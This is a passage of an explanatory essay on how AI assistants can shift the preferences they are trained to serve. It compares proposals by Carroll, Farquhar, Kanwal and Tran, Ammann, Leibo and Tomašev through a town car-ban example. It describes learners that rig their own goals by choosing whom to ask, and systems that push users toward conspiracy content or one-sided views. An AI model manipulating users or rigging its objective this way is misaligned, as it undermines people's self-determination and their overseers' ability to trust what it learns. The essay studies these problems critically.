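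In the first row, the ordinary learner can already predict the mother's answer but still walks over to ask her, because only her spoken answer makes banking its goal. Going straight to the money would have been better under either goal. In the second row, it avoids asking and goes for the money, because hearing "doctor" would leave it with the less rewarding goal. In the last row, it asks the father because he is closer. The comparison favors the counterfactual learner by design, since the mother's answer is the standard, but the behavior in the first two rows would be hard to defend under any standard.

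In the town, the corresponding goal would be to serve the preferences residents would have posted next spring if the assistant had stayed off. Persuading residents wouldn't change that goal, but it might still help the assistant achieve it. An assistant that concluded that 55 percent would have wanted the full ban could persuade the others to support it so that the ban went smoothly. The assistant would also need to estimate what residents would have posted, with all the difficulties already described.

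This construction requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Even in their example, someone has to define "asking" and "parent". In the town, the company would have to define who counts as a resident and what it means for the assistant to be off. If it got this wrong, residents might object once the assistant was on, but their objections wouldn't change the goal, which depends only on what they would have said with it off.

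### When nobody is left unexposed

All of these estimates become harder as more people use assistants. The people who still don't use one are increasingly unusual, so their opinions are a poor guide to what everyone else would think without one. More of their friends also use assistants. As the weight they give to those friends approaches 1, the estimated effect approaches zero, even if the true effect is 14.3 points. Pooling feedback from several assistants doesn't help.

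The company could still withhold the assistant from randomly chosen people for a month. But if half of its effect remained by then, 62 percent of them would report supporting the full ban, and the estimated effect would be about 7 points, which measures only what changes after a month without the assistant. Posts from before the release would remain the only direct record of the town without it. The street, the bus service and the options have all changed since, so those posts can't show what residents would think of them now.

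## Choosing which preferences, or which standard, a system should serve

Suppose the company learns that 55 percent of residents would have supported the full ban without the assistant, and that 69 percent support it now. It still doesn't know which figure the assistant should act on. The residents who changed their minds may have learned from the assistant that the fumes outside the school are dangerous, in which case going back to 55 percent would ignore what they now know. Or they may have heard one side so often that they stopped thinking about the other.

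The same question arises with one person. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant couldn't work out which request to follow just from a complete record of how her preferences changed.

### Five more ways to score a changing person

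Carroll and colleagues examine rules that score a system by a person's current, initial or final preferences, and five others meant to limit what the system can gain by influencing that person.

One rule uses the preferences the person would have had at each step if the system had done nothing. For each step, the developer takes every state of mind θ the person might have been in under inaction, and weights its score by its probability:

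total = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(step t)

This lets preferences develop without letting the system choose their direction. In a variant of the Bob example, he starts out as a conspiracy theorist but would lose interest after one step if the system did nothing. Over three steps, the first is therefore scored by his conspiracy-minded preferences, and the other two by the preferences he would have after losing interest. The system does best by showing him conspiracy content once and then stopping, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, even though Bob wants more after seeing it. Scoring every step by his initial preferences would have kept him a conspiracy theorist throughout.

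The rule fails for Derek, who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. Without the assistant, he would keep his ambition and never act on it, so every step is scored by that ambition. The assistant therefore pushes him into poetry, just as it did when steps were scored by his initial preferences. The rule also doesn't help people whose preferences would have gotten worse without the assistant. If a teenager would have started smoking anyway, the assistant serves the wishes he would have as a smoker.

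Under a stricter rule, the system maximizes the score given by current preferences, but it may use only policies that leave the probabilities of the person's states of mind the same as under the inaction baseline. Current preferences would be a reasonable guide if the system couldn't change them. But in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing. The town's assistant couldn't tell a resident the truth about the fumes if doing so might change her mind.

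The rule also permits more than it seems to, because it compares probabilities. Suppose a resident had a one-half probability of coming to support the full ban, depending on which neighbor she happened to meet. An assistant could keep her from meeting either neighbor, flip a coin to decide which side to persuade her of, and still satisfy the rule, because the probability would remain one half.

One-step optimization maximizes the score for the current step and ignores later ones. Besides its problem with clickbait, it doesn't help a person who is already in a bad state. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when he arrives, he prefers conspiracy content at every step, so the system keeps showing it and he never loses interest.

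A developer could instead pick one privileged set of preferences and score everything by it. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if she picks well. But picking well across everything an assistant does is difficult, and the choice is a moral judgment that can't be derived from the data. Even a sensible choice can backfire. If she privileges Derek's ambition because it is his deepest wish, the assistant turns him into someone who no longer has it.

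### Why the most cautious rule often permits only inaction

The last of the five rules is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability). It lets the system act only if the person would judge the result at least as good as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. Among the policies that pass this test, the developer picks one for which no other passing policy is better for one state of mind and worse for none. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether 100 points for the influenced Bob outweigh −100 for the original one, and it permits influence that he would welcome in every state of mind he could reach.

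Inaction always passes, because it ties with itself. Any other policy fails if the person would prefer inaction in even one state of mind. The original Bob prefers inaction to the content, so every policy that ever shows it fails.

The list of states of mind is also very long because it includes every state that some policy could produce, even policies the company would never use. If a manipulative assistant could turn a resident into someone who hated receiving bus timetables, that imaginary resident's objection could stop the real assistant from sending the real resident one. The more ways a system could influence people, the more such objections it faces and the less it is allowed to do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing passes, the developer should ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran object that a rule that usually recommends inaction makes the problem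 trivial instead of solving it.

ParetoUD can also be too permissive because it compares totals. Suppose a resident is undecided but could become a supporter of the full ban or a defender of cars. The invented scores below show how much better or worse than inaction each of these selves would consider one conversation.

| What the assistant does | Undecided | Supporter | Defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
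| Sends the bus timetable | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Argues for the full ban | −1 | 5 | −5 |

Providing ten timetables scores 20, 10 and 10 for the three selves. Providing nine timetables and one argument for the ban scores 17, 14 and 4. Both policies pass, and neither scores higher for all three selves, so the developer may pick either. A sufficiently useful assistant could therefore occasionally push a resident toward the ban against her wishes, because its other services make up for the harm.

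The rules give different results for the Bob who starts out as a conspiracy theorist.

| Rule | What the system does over three steps |
| --- | --- |
| Preferences under inaction | Shows the content once, then stops |
| No departure from inaction | Never shows it |
| One step at a time | Shows it every time |
| Privileged preferences, if the developer picks the original Bob's | Never shows it |
| Privileged preferences, if she picks the conspiracy theorist's | Shows it every time |
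| ParetoUD | Never shows it |

### Two cases with the same numbers

Most people would say the system should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100.

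These numbers are identical to Bob's, and the actions change the two people in the same way. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, since her energetic self seems to represent her better. Others would call this paternalistic and say the trainer should respect her wish for peace. If you believe Bob's system should do nothing and Diana's should act, no general formula based only on the scores and the transitions can give the right answer for both.

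One objection is that a fuller model would record facts this one omits, such as that Diana presumably chose to have a trainer. Carroll and colleagues agree that the model is incomplete but doubt that developers could list every morally relevant fact and get people to reflect those facts in their scores. A developer can write a separate rule for each of two small examples, but an assistant that answers questions about exercise, religion, politics and street closures needs a rule that works in cases nobody has examined.

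A developer can't avoid choosing which preferences to serve by treating the person's state of mind as part of the situation and using a single reward function that depends on it. In practice, this either amounts to scoring by current preferences or leaves the choice open. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once a developer has chosen any of these rules, she can rewrite the task as an ordinary one with a fixed reward. The mathematics doesn't determine which rule she should choose.

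### Leaving the changed preferences out of the score

Another approach is to remove the reward for changing the person. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of a situation delicate if a system shouldn't use them as a means to an end. A person's preferences are one example. An answer can affect its score by changing what happens to her, which she then judges, or by changing her preferences and so how she judges. Their method trains the system only on effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

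To calculate such a score, the developer combines the actual outcome with preferences from a different course of events:

score(answer) = R(outcome of this answer, preferences after a default answer)

The undecided resident described earlier would give more thumbs-ups if she were certain. When the path through her preferences is excluded, the assistant gets credit only for thumbs-ups at the rate she would give them while undecided, so it never makes up for the ones it loses while persuading her.

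The assistant may still change her mind, because the score does not penalize this. Suppose a vivid, one-sided answer scores 8 because it is easy to read, and a balanced answer scores 7. The one-sided answer also raises her support for the ban by 5 points. The path-specific score does not count that change, so the assistant gives the one-sided answer. A penalty of half a point for each point of change in her support would lower that answer's score to 5.5, and the assistant would give the balanced one. The learner that moved the town from 55 to 69 percent also gained nothing from the shift, so removing an incentive would not have stopped it.

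The method also relies on an estimate of what she would have preferred after the default answer. Carroll and colleagues group it with scoring by preferences under inaction, and it has the same problem in Derek's case. It excludes good effects as well as bad ones, so a reading tutor would get no credit for helping a child come to enjoy reading.

### Endorsement after reflection

If a person's preferences at any one time are not the right standard, perhaps the system should serve what she would endorse after thinking it over. Philosophers have described idealized versions of this standard. For Roderick Firth (1952), the right judgment is the one an ideal observer who knows everything relevant would make. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) appeals to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

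Nobody can directly measure what a person's better self would want, because nobody can reach that state of mind. A learner would have to infer it from what actual people say and do, which requires separating their wishes from their mistakes. Carroll and colleagues cite proofs that this separation is impossible in general without further assumptions. In practice, whoever supplied those assumptions would be deciding what everyone's better self wants.

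A more practical way to learn residents' considered preferences would be to bring a random sample of them together for a weekend, let them question experts on both sides, and then ask them about the car ban. The developer would measure their answers, and the residents would decide, although the organizers would choose the experts and the questions. Reflection also has limits, because some experiences change what people value in ways they can't foresee. A resident who has never lived on a car-free street may not be able to tell whether she would like it just by thinking about it.

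Kanwal and Tran include endorsement in a formal framework. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires that when the person looks back at the end of the period, her dissatisfaction is below a set tolerance. She counts as dissatisfied if she thinks some readily available alternative would have been better.

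Taken alone, this has the weakness of scoring by final preferences. Bob would look back as a conspiracy theorist and approve. Kanwal and Tran rely on the other four limits to prevent this:

- The system shouldn't increase conflict among a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Their example is someone who works to support her family until the work itself harms the family.
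- It may not move her preferences too far from a baseline.
- It may not make her factual beliefs less accurate, on average, where her preferences depend on them.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on influence needs more work. It caps the distance at each time step between her expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, and it sets a budget for the sum of these distances. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but each distance includes all the change so far. In the town, support for the full ban rose to 57.5, 59.8 and 61.9 percent in the first three rounds, so the distances from 55 percent were 2.5, 4.8 and 6.9 points. A cap of 5 points would stop the process in the third round, even though support never rose by more than 2.5 points in one round. To limit speed, they would have to compare each distance with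 the one before.

The budget counts a lasting change again at every step, so a permanent change of one point uses as much of it in 100 steps as a 50-point change that lasts two steps. The measure also compares averages, so it might register no influence from an assistant that was equally likely to make a resident a fanatic for either side.

The limits can also conflict. If a true report on the fumes raised a resident's support by 15 points, it would make her beliefs more accurate but break a cap of 10 points. Since a policy must satisfy every limit, the assistant couldn't share the report.

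The person judges the result, but designers and institutions set the tolerances, the distance measure and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open. They suggest that the right baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor rather than no tutor, and acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence.

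### How the change came about

A developer could also look at how a preference changed, rather than which one resulted. Nora Ammann takes this approach in *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024), which centers on self-determination, a person's ability to direct how their own values develop. By this standard, a system can go wrong by causing an illegitimate change or by preventing a legitimate one. An assistant that talked a resident out of every new idea would fail even if her preferences never changed.

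This is why Bob and Diana can need different treatment even though their numbers are the same. If Diana hired the trainer, knows what its nudges are for and can turn it off, she is still directing the change. Bob may have had no idea that the system was making him a conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran point to a related distinction that bioethicists draw in accounts of informed consent, between a patient's autonomous preferences and those formed under coercion or illness.

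To apply the idea, an auditor would examine the assistant's conversations to see whether its claims were true, whether it disclosed any side it was taking, and whether the resident could easily get another view or stop. Some of this is possible even when everyone has been exposed to the assistant, because it doesn't depend on estimating what residents would otherwise have thought. That is an advantage over every rule that needs an inaction baseline. Somebody still has to write the conditions, most likely a regulator or the company itself.

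The hard cases are those in which the process that shapes people's preferences appears fair. People who wrote with an assistant's opinionated suggestions moved toward the view those suggestions favored, even when researchers had warned them about the bias, so disclosure doesn't guarantee self-determination. An assistant could also tell the residents of a town only true things and still shift the whole town's views in one direction by choosing which true things to mention, without breaking a rule in any single conversation.

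### The standard for the job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target. They regard preferences as stand-ins for people's values, norms and reasons. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. On this view, an annotator who marks one response as better is judging whether it is a good example of its kind, such as a good summary or good advice, rather than reporting a personal wish.

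A good librarian asked about the ban finds the best material on each side, whether 55 or 69 percent of the town supports it, and the town's assistant could do the same. The developer would measure how well its answers meet agreed criteria, for instance by having trained reviewers check whether an answer gave the main arguments for each option. The assistant could then answer a question without her first having to estimate what each resident would have wanted in its absence.

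This settles how the assistant should talk to residents, but not what the town should do with its street. People also disagree about what the role requires. Some residents may want the assistant to act like a librarian, and others may want an adviser who will recommend something. Negotiation could resolve this, but at present companies mostly write the standards themselves. The best-known examples are Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how each company's models should behave.

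Leibo and colleagues also move away from individual preferences, but they rely more on what communities already do. They propose appropriateness rather than alignment as the standard, meaning a community's shared sense of what someone should or shouldn't do in a given situation. In their view, societies work despite real disagreement because they have ways of resolving conflicts. Talk of aligning AI, they say, tends to assume instead that a society has some deep common objective and that disagreements come from misunderstanding. Aiming for alignment may then mean imposing one group's values on the others.

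Leibo and colleagues define norms as behaviors that a community encourages or discourages through widely shared patterns of approval and disapproval. People can state explicit norms, including laws, as rules. They follow implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, without being able to state them precisely. Appropriate behavior depends on the setting, so a corporate support forum and a comedy forum need different moderators. Leibo and colleagues see a chatbot as moderating its own output in a similar way.

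For the town, this means the residents can settle the ban by a vote, and the developer needn't discover what they really want. The assistant needs to learn what the town considers proper for an adviser before a vote. It would learn this from people's reactions, such as complaints, praise and moderators' decisions. Leibo and colleagues say that no one person can change what is appropriate among strangers, though people can change it by deliberate collective action.

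They acknowledge that what a community finds appropriate is often arbitrary and can keep bad behavior in place. If everyone in town disapproved of criticizing the mayor, an assistant that fitted in perfectly would not criticize him either.

### Norms that move

A standard can also become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) considers assistants that serve people's recorded values so faithfully that they keep people's actual values from changing. In its model, each user has values V and a personal assistant that keeps a record M of them. E stands for the values that best suit current conditions. In each time step, experience moves V a fraction w of the way toward E, and the assistant's influence moves V a fraction α of the way toward M. The assistant also moves M a fraction λ of the way toward V.

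If conditions change at a steady speed, and we leave out influence among users, the user ends up behind them by

lag = (1 + α/λ) / w

time steps. In their default settings, w is 0.05 and both α and λ are 0.1. The user would be 20 steps behind without the assistant's influence and is 40 behind with it. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120. The user may not notice, because in this model people decide how much to rely on an assistant by how well it matches them. If both fall behind together, the match remains good.

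Tomašev and colleagues prove that stronger influence (a larger α) always increases the total error. This result depends heavily on their model, in which the assistant can only pull people back toward what they used to value and can't tell them anything new about the world. Although they call α "alignment strength", they acknowledge that it could be seen as a type of influence, so the result isn't a reason to want an assistant that follows its user's wishes less closely.

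One possible remedy is to update the assistant's record faster. In the formula, the assistant's drag disappears as λ becomes large, so an assistant that updated immediately would add almost no lag. This helps in the model because the assistants repeat each person's own past values, which become outdated. It would not correct the bias of the town's assistant, which exaggerated the majority. There, retraining on people's latest posts carried the learner to 69 percent.

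Tomašev and colleagues prefer to let α vary, so that the assistant's pull weakens when the user's values are far from what conditions require and recovers once she has caught up. In their simulation of a sudden change, this let users adapt who would otherwise have stayed stuck. If the pull weakened but the record didn't also update faster, the old record remained and pulled users back afterward.

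To use this method, someone would have to measure how far a person's values are from those that suit the times, and so decide whose values are out of date. A developer who was sure that car-free streets were the future would make the assistant hold residents who like cars less firmly to their current values, but would not do the same for residents who already agreed with her. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their model can't distinguish adaptation from harmful change, such as an erosion of human rights protections. When the change is harmful, an assistant that held people to their older values might protect them.

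Conditions also depend partly on people. In an extension of the model, institutions respond to the population's average values, so users who change slowly also slow the institutions. If institutions respond as fast as people learn from experience, and the other settings keep their default values, social change runs at a third of the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, compared with half without the assistants' influence. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. An assistant that learned its norms from such a society would find them stable, partly because of its own influence.

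### Norms and endorsements are learned from language too

All these proposals face the objection that a learner can influence norms, considered judgments and ideas of legitimacy as well as preferences. It learns about all of these from what people write, say and approve of. If a developer asked the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment what makes good advice, for example, the resulting standard might favor flattery. Carroll and colleagues note that their framework could represent the preferences of a whole collective, which would raise the problem of whose preferences count again at the level of the group.

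A supporter of role norms can answer that norms are harder to change than preferences. The town could write its norms down, date them, and keep using a standard from before the assistant arrived until residents amended it in public, with reasons. A resident can drift toward supporting the full ban in private without leaving any record, but if someone proposed that a good adviser should always agree with the user, critics would have a written proposal to object to.

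The critic can reasonably reply that one person can't shift a norm, but an assistant that everyone uses can influence everyone at once, including those who propose amendments and those who object. A standard fixed on a given date also becomes outdated, and the town couldn't write one for a use of AI that nobody had imagined. The protection is weakest for implicit norms, because nobody can write them down. An assistant has to learn these norms from people's reactions, which it may have shaped.

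Supporters of endorsement also argue that reflection can expose influence. A developer could show Bob what he was like before, which items the system showed him and what it gained from doing so, then ask him again. If he rejects his new views, the developer has learned something his clicks would not have revealed. The evidence so far is discouraging, since the writers whom Röttger and colleagues warned about distortion behaved no differently, but a short notice before a writing task is a weak test of reflection. A weekend of discussion without the assistant might do better, though participants would still arrive with whatever they had absorbed over the previous year.

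Defenders of legitimacy conditions, and Leibo and colleagues with their conflict-resolution mechanisms, could reply that a decision can have authority even if the people making it were influenced. Voters have always influenced one another, and a fair election still binds the losers. On this view, a decision's authority depends on whether everyone could speak, hear the other side and vote freely. The town could then accept a 69 percent vote for the full ban, provided that the assistant had followed the campaign rules.

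This is probably the best answer to the objection, because it doesn't require a group of people whom the assistant never reached. But it does require rules that cover the relevant influence, and election rules mostly deal with parties and campaigners who want a particular result. The town's assistant wasn't aiming for any result and may have broken no rule, yet it greatly enlarged the majority. The rules would have to cover the total effect of its advice as well as the conduct of each conversation, and the town would again have to estimate what people would have chosen without that advice.

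Someone who favors using preferences could use this to argue that the other targets don't avoid the original difficulty, but they do reduce how often it matters. An assistant can follow a librarian's standard in thousands of ordinary conversations without anyone estimating a counterfactual. The town needs that estimate only when it has reason to think the standard is failing.

Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people help one another acceptably without an agreed theory of which self to serve. A friend of Derek's might encourage him to try a poetry class and see how he liked it. But the friend would notice if Derek was miserable, and other friends might give him different advice. An assistant that serves a whole town may give thousands of people the same encouragement before anyone checks how they are doing.
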